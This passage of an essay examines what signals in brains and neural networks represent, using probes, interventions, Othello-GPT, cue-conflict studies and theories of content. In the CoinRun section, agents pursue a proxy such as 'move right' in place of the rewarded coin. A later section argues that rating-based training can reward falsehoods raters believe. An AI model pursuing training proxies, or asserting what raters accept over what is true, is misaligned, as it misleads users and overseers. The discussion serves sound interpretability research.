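Frances Egan gives content an even smaller role. As Heemskerk reconstructs her view, a theory of a mental ability needs only the mathematical function the system computes, the processes that compute it, and facts about what normally accompanies the system's internal states. Saying that a state represents faces is a gloss that helps readers see why the theory matters to them. The researcher could just as well have said that the state represents two dots above a curved line.

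We can explain the bolter's behavior without mentioning representation. A dark patch triggers the signal, the signal makes the animal run, and a lion is close in 19% of these cases. This explains both why running saves the animal from lions and why it often runs needlessly.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards and argues that content sometimes meets them. Under those standards, a theory must use content to tell internal states apart, so that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. The content must also be determined by a natural relation rather than by the researcher's convenience.

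Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study in which Chang and Tsao recorded from macaque brain cells that respond to faces. They described each face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds performed the same calculation, multiplying each of the 50 numbers by a weight and adding the results. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao told the two kinds of cell apart by their content rather than by the calculation.

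Egan could answer that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains the weights' values, which depend on the facial features each weight corresponds to. That is a fair point, but Egan's third component already includes facts about which things occur together. Heemskerk objects that these facts cover too much, since hands also occur with faces. He would limit a state's content to what earlier cells can distinguish and later cells can decode. He admits that Chang and Tsao showed what researchers could decode, and only hypothesised that the monkey's brain decodes it too.

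Even if Heemskerk is right, his argument doesn't show that the signal represents a lion. He notes that flies may make a toad more likely to feed even though the toad can perhaps decode only little black dots. He also considers it a gloss to say that Chang and Tsao's cells represent faces, because the study gave "face" no technical definition. The bolter's visual system can't tell a lion from a cloud, so by this standard its signal would represent something like "dark patch of a certain size". Someone can therefore hold that signals really have contents and still consider "lion signal" a gloss.

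### Claims no finer than the evidence

Whichever view is right, researchers can avoid claiming more about a signal than they have tested. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster what level they thought about representation at and what level they published at. None said they published at a higher level than they thought at, and some said they published at a lower one. The poll was small and informal, but such caution is sensible. The table applies this caution to the grazing animal.

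| Finding (invented) | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The signal occurs in 95% of moments with a large shadow and 2% of those without one | It carries information about large shadows | It represents large shadows and not lions |
| The animal stops running from shadows when an experimenter silences the signal | Its running depends on the signal | It runs because it takes shadows for lions |
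| The animal runs when an experimenter triggers the signal with nothing there | The signal is enough to make it run | It hallucinates a lion |
| The animal also searches the grass and stops for a buffalo | "Lion" explains its behaviour better than "large shadow" or "flee" | The signal means "lion", and no other content is possible |

People reporting these experiments should name the contents that the researchers compared. For the bolter, they could say that a dark patch on the eye triggers the signal, that the signal makes the animal run, and that the experiments did not distinguish "lion", "danger" and "flee". For the searcher, they could add that "lion" did better than "large shadow", and say whether anyone tried a leopard. If they call the signal false when a cloud triggers it, they should also name the theory of content they are using, since Millikan's and Neander's theories differ on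 this.

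## Testing a learned signal in a neural network

Suppose an artificial neural network controls a simulated grazing animal, the agent. Each unit in the network holds a number, called its activity. A unit typically multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The first units receive a picture of the agent's surroundings, and the last ones determine whether it runs. Like the grazing animal, the agent loses 1 point for running and 20 for staying near a lion. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce these losses.

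In training, every lion comes with a dark patch, and dark patches never appear without lions. The trained agent runs from every lion it meets, and one unit inside the network becomes active just before each escape. Its activity is close to 1 at those moments and close to 0 at all others. This unit is the agent's signal. (The agent is invented, and so are all the numbers about it.)

Correlation can't show whether the agent's signal represents a lion or a patch. Lions and large shadows sometimes occurred separately in the animal's record, but the lion and the patch always occur together in the agent's training, so every probability an observer calculates for "lion" is the same for "patch". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for a similar situation, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to different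 behaviour outside it.

An experimenter has far more control over this agent than over an animal. The experimenter can easily draw a lion without a patch, or a patch without a lion, and leave every other pixel unchanged. The experimenter can also copy the network and show each copy a single picture, so the network starts every trial in the same state. In the turkeys and mice, what they had seen earlier could affect how they responded. The experimenter can also set the activity of one unit to any value without directly changing its neighbours.

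| What the unit responds to (invented) | Lion with patch | Lion alone | Patch alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| The lion's outline | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Either of them | active | active | active | inactive |
| Only both together | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |

All four kinds of unit would have been equally successful in training, and four pictures are enough to tell them apart. But the pictures only separate the patch from the lion's outline, which is another cue. In the simulation, an entry in the program makes something a lion and determines whether the agent loses 20 points. If the experimenter changes that entry without drawing anything, the unit can't respond to the change, because the network receives only the picture.

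### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind, using a network trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it, the network still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the network had kept its abilities but used them to pursue something other than what had earned the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment as its example of the problem.

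An agent on its way to the end will sometimes run into the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. This small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than an attempt to find the coin.

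Ruling out "coin" still left at least two candidates, the wall at the end and the direction "right". Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. In 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept choosing to move right, and the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

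The critic therefore seems to respond to the wall, while the actor behaves as if following the instruction "move right". A single agent can contain two signals that respond to different things but that training never separated. Anyone making a claim about what "the agent" represents needs to specify which part they mean.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, which put the colour and the shape in different places. Excluding trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the learning method or the way the two objects looked on the screen.

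### What further training would do

Copying also lets us run counterfactual tests that we could only imagine for the grazing animal. To test Fodor's condition, we can cut any connection in one copy and leave the others intact. But the result still depends on whether we break a cue's link at the picture or at the unit, and having a perfect copy doesn't help us choose.

Buckner's test is easier to apply. The experimenter can keep training one copy of the network in a world where dark patches alone are harmless, and another in a world where falling rocks also cast dark patches. The unit may come to follow the lion's outline in the first copy but keep following the patch in the second. Because the same network could develop either way, the test gives an answer only after we decide which environment counts.

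In CoinRun, a few exceptions in training were enough to change what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues found that it went for the coin far more reliably if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough, and an agent that Langosco's group trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the location until they scattered the cheese over quite a large region.

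Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a mathematical reason why rare exceptions may fail to teach an agent the true goal. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and only a fraction α of the training levels distinguishes the true goal from a substitute, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training is never perfect, so suppose it may stop at any agent whose average loss is at most ε. If α is at most ε, training may stop at an agent that pursues the substitute, though the argument doesn't show how often this will happen.

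Their alternative is to keep looking for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and train it on those. An agent that goes to the corner would then meet more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that if this training gets within ε of its own best result, the agent's average loss will be at most ε on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but didn't always succeed. These methods also need levels that separate the two goals and a reliable reward in those levels, so searching among the available scenes can't help if every one of them pairs lions with patches.

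For our agent, the type of exception matters as well as the number. The agent loses 1 point by running from a bare patch, but by missing a lion that has no patch it loses 19 more than it would have by running. One such lion therefore pushes the network toward responding to outlines with the same strength as 19 bare patches push it toward ignoring patches. With many such lions and few bare patches, training would tend to produce a unit that responds to either cue.

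The programmer can also keep a complete record of training, which nobody has for the grazing animal's ancestors. But the lion and the patch were both there each time running helped, so the record doesn't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander.

### Shape against texture

Other early experiments set two visual cues against each other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used a computer program to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. They showed the resulting cue-conflict images to people and to image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One image had a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and a standard network called ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

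When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same type of network on photographs that they had repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The network's share of shape matches rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, not the network's design.

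Later work suggests that the original images exaggerated the preference for texture. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so the texture filled more of the picture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that the preference weakened steadily as the experimenters faded the background to white. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The human participants may have been biased towards shape, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' shapes.

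Burgert's group removed one cue at a time instead. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into large squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. It kept 28% when they used smaller squares, which also breaks up the shapes of parts. With the smaller squares, people kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. On this evidence, the older networks relied mainly on the shapes of small parts. The choice between "shape" and "texture" had hidden this possibility.

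Removing a cue shows whether the network needs it. If the agent's unit responds to either the patch or the outline, removing the patch from a picture of a lion does not change its response, even though the patch alone would trigger it. Setting the two cues against each other instead shows which one determines the response when both are present.

Even a fair conflict between cues can mislead if researchers report only which cue the network chose more often. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures with one that identifies 80% and 20%. Both get the same score for preferring shape, though the first hardly recognises anything. On the original images, networks that could choose from all their usual labels named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so most of their answers were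 neither.

### Too wide to fit

Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, ran a similar test on models much larger than these image-recognition networks, among them Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models answered questions about pictures of computer-generated blocks on a grey floor. In one picture, a pink cube looks too wide to pass between a cylinder and a sphere, because it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60. But the cube is nearer the camera. On the floor, it is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it would fit. These three models answered that it would not, but they answered correctly when Dan showed them a map of the scene from above.

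Dan made the widths in the picture point to the right answer in exactly half of these questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at medium difficulty. Each row is based on 30 questions.

| The block | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| fits and looks as if it does | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| doesn't fit and looks too wide | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| fits but looks too wide | 53 | 20 | 57 |
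| doesn't fit but looks narrow enough | 83 | 47 | 43 |

Lower scores in the last two rows alone don't prove that the models follow the picture, because those questions might be harder for other reasons. Dan adjusted for several of these, such as how close the widths were and how much of each object was hidden, and gaps of 24 to 56 percentage points remained. The evidence is weaker for questions about whether two blocks touch, because in every such question where the picture was misleading, another object also hid part of the scene.

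When the models received the blocks' exact positions and a definition of each relation, they got 99 to 100% right. So they can work out what fits, and the mistakes come from reading the layout from the picture. The three models were set to reason only briefly in these tests. Longer reasoning reduced the gap for Opus 5.5 from 32 points to 10.

Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above, and the result bears directly on the distality problem. A picture taken at an angle shortens distances away from the camera. If we copied positions straight from these pictures, a typical map would have 0.61 of the true depth relative to its width. Dan measured how much of this shortening a model corrects with an index:

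ln(m/c) / ln(1/c)

where m is the depth-to-width ratio of the model's map, compared with the true ratio, and c is the same figure for the copy. The index is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for the true layout. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.60, which is near the partial correction that people make when they look at real scenes.

Opus 5.5's maps lie between the picture and the scene, so a test that allows only "picture" or "scene" as an answer would misdescribe it. We could say that it represents the scene inaccurately, but a defender of the nearer content could say that it accurately represents a partly corrected picture. The index measures how far the correction goes, but we can't use it to decide which description is right.

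### Reading the activity with a probe

So far the experimenter has changed the network's input and recorded its output. In a network, the experimenter can also record the activity of every unit and train a probe, a simple model that estimates a property from this activity. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activity, as linear decoders do for brain activity, and adds a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the total is positive when the property is present and negative when it isn't.

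If the experimenter used the agent's original training pictures, a probe for lions and a probe for patches would be identical, because every picture has both properties or neither. The probe must therefore be trained on some pictures that have only one of the properties. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a real case, in which Levinstein and Herrmann's probes classified statements as true or false from a language model's activity, with 72 to 97% accuracy. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanied truth in the original statements.

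Yetman replies that such a probe has still found information about truth, if only indirectly. He says cells in the first visual area of the brain respond most directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain uses their activity as information about objects. This is a fair defence of probes as a way to find information. It doesn't help us choose between lion and patch, because we still need to know whether activity that follows the patch counts as information about the lion.

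A neural network, like a brain, may not use the information that can be decoded from its activity. Dan found signs of this in two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A linear probe could read each block's position on the floor from the models' internal activity about as well as from exact measurements of the picture. But the maps these models drew kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true depth relative to width. Much of the information inside the models was lost before it reached the maps.

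### Two agents with the same escape unit

An activation intervention, which directly changes a network's internal activity, can show whether the network uses a unit. Suppose an experimenter sets the agent's escape unit to 1 while the picture is empty, and the agent runs. The experimenter then sets the unit to 0 while the picture shows a lion and a patch, and the agent stays put. In these scenes, the unit's activity is enough to make the agent run, and the agent doesn't run without it.

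Two agents could have networks that are identical from the escape unit onwards but differ before it, with one responding to lions' outlines and the other to dark patches. In both, the picture can affect running only through the unit. If the experimenter sets the unit to the same value in both agents, they will do the same thing, running at 1 and staying at 0, because what happens next depends only on the unit's activity and not on what normally causes it. So if one unit means "lion" and the other means "patch", changing the units can't show which is which.

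Someone who thinks that the consumer determines content might say that both units have the same content, since both networks use them in the same way. Neander would say that their contents differ. The intervention supports neither view, because both sides expect the same result.

### Mine or black

Interventions can tell us more when a network has many possible responses, as in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves such as A4, E6 and B3. The model was given no information about the board or the rules. Yetman reports that, at its best, it made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When the researchers left a quarter of the possible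 games out of its training, it still scored 99.98%, so it can't simply have memorised sequences.

*Emergent World Representations* then used probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did worse than more complicated ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means it belongs to the player about to move. The probe in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) turned 512 activity values into three scores for each square. It was right for 90.8% of squares using the first layer, and for 99.5% from the sixth layer on.

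Arithmetic shows why the two questions differ. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. Suppose the network's activity contains m. A linear probe that uses m to read the colour will be right on black's turns and wrong on white's. A more complicated probe can multiply m by t and be right on both. Information about "black" is therefore in the network too, but later layers would have to do that multiplication to use it.

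On a consumer-based theory, the rules also support reading the signal as "mine" rather than "black". Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so a single procedure works for both colours if the network tracks "mine".

The researchers also added a fixed set of numbers, a vector, to the network's activity. This changed the probe's reading of one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. So the model uses this information when it chooses moves. But on any single turn, the intervention can't separate the two contents, because if black is about to move, making a disc "mine" is the same change as making it black.

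To test whether the vector means "mine" or "black", an experimenter could add it on white's turn. The predicted moves should then suit a board with a white disc on that square if the vector means "mine", or a black disc if it means "black". Since a single linear probe can read "mine" on both players' turns, we should expect the white disc result. This is a much better test than setting the agent's escape unit, because the two possible meanings predict different moves.

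Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven had learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar, so the result doesn't seem peculiar to one network. But the moves in Othello determine where every disc is, so no experiment on the game can present a board without the moves that produced it. "This disc is mine" and "the moves so far leave a disc of mine here" are always true together. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

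### When an intervention misleads

An agent with two escape units will still run if the experimenter silences only one, like an animal with a second pathway from its eyes to its legs. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither contributes to escape. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment, which would have burned even if one of them had been prevented.

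Othello-GPT may have a backup of this kind. Near the end of a game, almost every empty square is a legal move, and the model often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. Changing its record of the board may then have little effect, although the same record matters earlier in the game. Yetman points out that we can run a network repeatedly on the same input with different parts changed, which we can't do with a burning house. This works well for two units, but with 50 units there are about a million billion combinations to try.

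A successful intervention can be just as hard to interpret if the activity carries several properties. Suppose a group of the agent's units carries information about both patches and the time of day. If changing the group's activity stops the agent running, the change to the time information may be responsible. Harding's remedy, which Yetman describes, is to train a probe for each property and check the probes after the intervention. If the patch reading changes and the time reading stays nearly the same, the intervention was specific enough. If both change, the experimenter may not be able to separate their effects.

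An experimenter can also push a network into a state that it never enters by itself. Suppose the escape unit's activity always stays between 0 and 1 in normal operation. If the experimenter sets it to 10 and the agent freezes, this doesn't show that the unit makes the agent freeze in normal operation. Even a value of 1 could be abnormal if all the other units are responding to an empty field. It is safer to record the unit's activity while a copy of the agent looks at a lion and use that value, but the value may still never occur in combination with the other units' activity.

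Researchers have used extreme values on real models. Yetman describes an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues identified a pattern of activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern can influence what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strength, when the model presumably never describes itself as the bridge.

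### Fitting an algorithm to a network

A more ambitious method, causal abstraction, tests a whole hypothesis about how a network works. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a few steps and specifies which activity in the network corresponds to each step. The researcher then changes a step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs match. If they match for every change, the researcher concludes that the network carries out the algorithm.

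Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that sufficiently flexible mappings can fit almost any algorithm to a network, so the method may not tell us whether our agent's network carries out an algorithm that looks for lions. Suppose, for example, that the escape unit has slightly different activity in each of the four kinds of scene, but exceeds 0.5 only when a patch is present. The agent runs whenever the activity is above 0.5, so it runs from patches and ignores lions without them. A researcher proposes instead that the network first decides whether there is a lion, then whether the patch matches (both present or both absent), and runs if the two answers are the same.

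| Scene (invented) | Unit's activity | "Is there a lion?" | "Does the patch match?" | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion with patch | 0.9 | yes | yes | runs |
| Patch alone | 0.8 | no | no | runs |
| Lion alone | 0.2 | yes | no | stays |
| Neither | 0.1 | no | yes | stays |

This story passes every test. For example, in an empty scene the answers are "no" and "yes". If we change the answer about the lion to "yes", the algorithm predicts that the agent will run. Under the mapping, the same change in the network is to raise the unit from 0.1 to 0.9, and when we do this, the agent runs. Yet the network only compares one number with 0.5, and the decision about lions comes from the mapping.

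One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. The activity values for "lion" in the table are 0.9 and 0.2, and "no lion" falls between them at 0.8, so no single threshold can separate the two, whereas a threshold of 0.5 separates patches perfectly. Simple mappings are reasonable to prefer because the next unit in a network can easily compute a weighted sum but can't look up values in a table. But then the signal's content depends partly on this restriction. In Othello-GPT, too, "mine" has an advantage over "black" partly because we prefer properties that a linear probe can read.

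The other remedy is to fix the mapping before the test. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any way of matching real actions to a model's interventions is circular if it has four properties they consider desirable. They suggest that successful science avoids this problem by using background knowledge and agreed procedures to limit which actions count. For a network, the researcher could choose the mapping using one set of pictures and then test it on others. If a fainter patch without a lion gives the unit an activity of 0.6, the table has no entry for that value, but the simple threshold correctly predicts that the agent will run.

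## What would make a learned signal mistaken

The simulated agent learned to run in a world where dark patches never appeared without lions. Suppose its escape unit responds to the patch, and the agent now encounters a patch without a lion. The unit activates, and the agent runs and loses 1 point unnecessarily. We could say that the unit wrongly represented a lion, or that the agent did what it had learned to do. To choose between these descriptions, we need a standard that the unit could fail to meet, and there are at least four.

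| Standard | What decides whether the unit was mistaken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | what the programmer wanted the agent to do | mistaken, if the programmer wanted it to run only from lions |
| The history of training | why training strengthened the unit | mistaken if the unit represents what made running worthwhile, but not if it represents what it learned to respond to |
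| Later feedback | how further training would change the unit | mistaken if the unit would come to follow lions better; no verdict if its weights are fixed |
| The agent's own detection of error | whether anything inside the agent registers a failure | not mistaken, since nothing does |

### Intentions, feedback and self-detection

The designer's intention is a good standard for deciding whether the agent needs fixing. It is less useful for a single unit, because the programmer wrote a scoring rule and a training procedure and had no intentions about that unit. The standard also makes the unit's content depend on the programmer's mind, just as the voltmeter's content depends on its builder's. Wentworth and Petersen make a similar point in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* about a language model that asserts that the earth is flat. ("Interp" is short for interpretability,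 the study of what happens inside neural networks.) The assertion is false, but only in the way a Wikipedia article can be false, because of how people read it.

Buckner's standard is later feedback, which requires an agent that keeps learning. Developers often fix a network's weights before release, and an agent with fixed weights may run from every bare patch it meets. Even an agent that keeps learning may get no useful feedback. It loses 1 point for running whether or not a lion is there, so if it always runs from patches, it gets the same score in both cases. It can discover that bare patches are harmless only by sometimes staying, which is one reason training procedures often make an agent try actions it wouldn't otherwise take.

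The same fact makes it hard for the agent to detect its own error. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) concerns states that can misrepresent in a demanding sense, where the failure is "recognized within the system's own organization" and not just by an observer. The agent would not meet this standard even if we gave it a critic that estimates how many points it is about to lose and counted any wrong estimate as a detected error. When the agent runs from a bare patch, the critic estimates a loss of 1 point and the agent loses 1 point, so the estimate is correct.

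An agent that also predicted its next few pictures would do better, because it would have a prediction error of its own if it predicted that a lion's outline would come into view and none did. The fault might still lie in the prediction rather than in the escape unit.

### What the penalty depends on

The history of training gives a more detailed answer, because we can write down how each encounter changes the network. Let ℓ be 1 if a lion is near and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that the agent runs. Its average loss is

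p + (1 − p) × 20ℓ

so the loss changes at a rate of 1 − 20ℓ as p rises. That is −19 when a lion is near and +1 when none is. Now let x be 1 if there is a dark patch and 0 if not, and suppose that the unit's activity is x multiplied by a weight w. On average, a training step changes w by

η × (20ℓ − 1) × s × x

where η sets the size of the step and s measures how strongly the unit's activity affects the probability of running.

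The lion and the patch appear in different factors of the formula. In training they always came together, so each encounter raised w by 19ηs, and a record of the encounters couldn't separate them. But we can use the formula to work out what would have happened if they had come apart. If the programmer had removed the lions and kept the patches, each encounter would have lowered w by ηs, and the agent would not have learned to run. If the programmer had removed the patches instead, w would have stayed the same, but running would still have been worthwhile, and the agent could have learned to run from the lion's outline.

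Lions therefore explain why running was worth learning, even though lions and patches always appeared together. The patch explains why the learning took place in this unit. Millikan would look for the unit's content in the factor that contains the lion, and Neander in the factor that contains the patch, so the formula makes their disagreement more exact but doesn't settle it.

The grazing animal's history left open whether the signal represents "lion" or "predator". The program can help us choose, because we can read in it whether the 20-point penalty applies to lions or to any predator. But if lions are the only predators in the simulation, both rules produce the same network. Two identical agents with identical experiences would then have units with different contents because they were trained under different rules, even though the difference between the rules never affected either agent.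 This is harder to accept than the verdict on Swampman, whose past is very different from that of the man he resembles.

The penalty can depend directly on lions only because the simulation includes them. In other kinds of training, the score depends on an intermediary between the network and the world.

| Kind of training | What the score depends on | A false output that can score well |
|---|---|---|
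| Supervised learning | an annotator's label | "lion", for a large dog that the annotator labelled a lion |
| Matching pictures with captions | which caption came with which picture | a match between a picture of a dog and its own caption, "lion" |
| Next-token prediction | the token that comes next in a text | the rest of a popular myth |
| Learning from human ratings | how people rank the outputs | a falsehood that the raters believe |

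Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 photographs and mislabels 30 large dogs as lions. A network that recognised lions perfectly would disagree with 30 of the labels, while a network that had learned the annotator's confusion would disagree with none. Training therefore favours the confused network, if it can learn the confusion at all. The training score gives us no reason to say that this network is wrong about the dogs, because all its answers match the labels, although we would naturally say that both the network and the annotator are wrong.

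Next-token prediction is further removed from the world, because its loss depends on which token comes next in a text, not on whether the text is true. A token is a word or part of a word, and the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text reads "People use only ten per cent of their", and the next token is "brains". A model that gave "brains" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Predicting "brains" is correct even though the sentence is false, so training makes the model more likely to complete the myth.

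### Can text give a model functions in the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models can represent the world, and so can misrepresent it. They are responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in their place. The octopus has no connection with coconuts, so its messages about them seem to mean something only to the castaways.

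Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can represent something in the world if it has a causal connection to that thing that carries information, and a history that gives the state a function. The connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard about it from others. Text connects a language model to uranium in much the same way.

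The function is harder to find in a language model, whose immediate function is only to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best source of a further function is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, partly by whether they are true. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. On their view, this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, so it misrepresents when it produces a false one. They add that the model can have this function without being right very often, and compare it with prey that frequently mistake harmless things for predators.

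They extend the argument, more tentatively, to models that learn a task from examples in a prompt, if the task has right answers in the world, and to models trained on games such as Othello, which may have to learn the rules to predict the next move.

Their argument also excludes some systems that seem closer to the world than models trained only on text. CLIP gets no such function from learning to match pictures with captions. SayCan is a robot that uses a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot acts in the world, but its successes and failures don't train the language model, so they can't give the model a function either.

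The weakest step in the argument is from rankings to truth. Running from clouds never helped the grazing animal's ancestors, but a falsehood that the raters believe earns the same reward as a truth. All rewarded answers share the feature that the raters preferred them, which suggests that the model's function is to produce statements that people accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters had instructions to reward truth, and that their preferences usually depended on the facts. This is a good answer only for subjects on which the raters knew or checked the facts.

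Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that causal relations and selection histories only give us one more description of how representations connect with the world, rather than the connection itself. This seems too quick, because a description can be correct without being the thing it describes, just as a theory of digestion can correctly describe digestion without digesting anything.

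### How far training resembles natural selection

Natural selection kept hearts because they pumped blood, and training strengthens a unit because of its effect on the loss. In both cases, we can ask which effect explains why the part is there. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points to Nicholas Shea's theory, which allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. On that theory, even Swampman's states would gain content once he had learned from some successes and failures.

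Training is less similar to natural selection in its details. In natural selection, animals in a population differ, and the successful ones leave more offspring. Training by gradient descent usually changes one network. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights together. Nothing reproduces, and the procedure makes each adjustment because it should reduce the loss, not because it has already done so. Neander's definition of a function refers to what earlier parts of the same type did, so it needs rewording for a unit in a network. We could say instead that a unit's function is the effect that led training to strengthen it.

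Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that people also select among whole models, soon abandoning the less successful ones. This is more like natural selection, but it might give the model a function without giving one to any particular unit.

Because training adjusts the whole network at once, a unit's activity can also track the patch without ever helping the agent. If the unit received the same input as the escape unit but had no effect on running, its activity would be a by-product, like the noise of the heart. Developers often save copies of a network during training, so an experimenter could silence the unit in each copy and see whether the loss rises. If the loss never rises, the unit is probably a by-product, unless another unit had the same effect.

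Other units help only in combination. Suppose unit A is active for lions and boulders, unit B is active only for boulders, and the agent runs when A is more active than B, so that it runs from lions but never from boulders. We shouldn't call A's activity for a boulder an error, because B cancels its effect and the agent behaves correctly. If anything here has the function of detecting lions, it is the two units together. A theory that assigns a function to each unit separately would miss that joint function.

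Wu thinks that explanations of this kind start too late. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but argues that teleosemantics applies only to states that something already uses to guide behaviour, and that we still need to explain how any system first came to use states this way.

We can watch this happen in the agent. Before training, the unit affects running through randomly set weights, and many training steps later it reliably makes the agent run. We can describe every step without mentioning content. Wu could reply that the unit is not yet being used in the required sense, but would then have to say what is missing. Still, the example shows that we cannot use the training formula to identify a moment when the unit first becomes able to misrepresent anything.

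### An error or a mixed meaning

The difference between an error and a unit with several causes matters to researchers who label the parts of real networks. They often look for a pattern of activity that occurs when, and only when, something such as a horse is present. Wentworth and Petersen point out that a pattern that does mean "horse" would fail this test if the network sometimes mistook a cow at night for a horse. Researchers might then call the pattern polysemantic (having more than one meaning) and say it means both "horse" and "cow at night". Correlations can't show whether the pattern has several meanings or has one meaning and is sometimes wrong. Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimised the pattern to do, though they don't insist this is the best solution.

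Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis says that different models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow because they are all approximating one underlying reality. The evidence is that inputs that produce similar activity in one model tend to produce similar activity in another.

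Landau and Keren reply that such similarities don't determine what the activity represents. For example, one agent might have a unit that follows lions, and another might have a unit that follows patches. On the training pictures, the two units are always active together, so a measure of this kind would score them as perfectly aligned.

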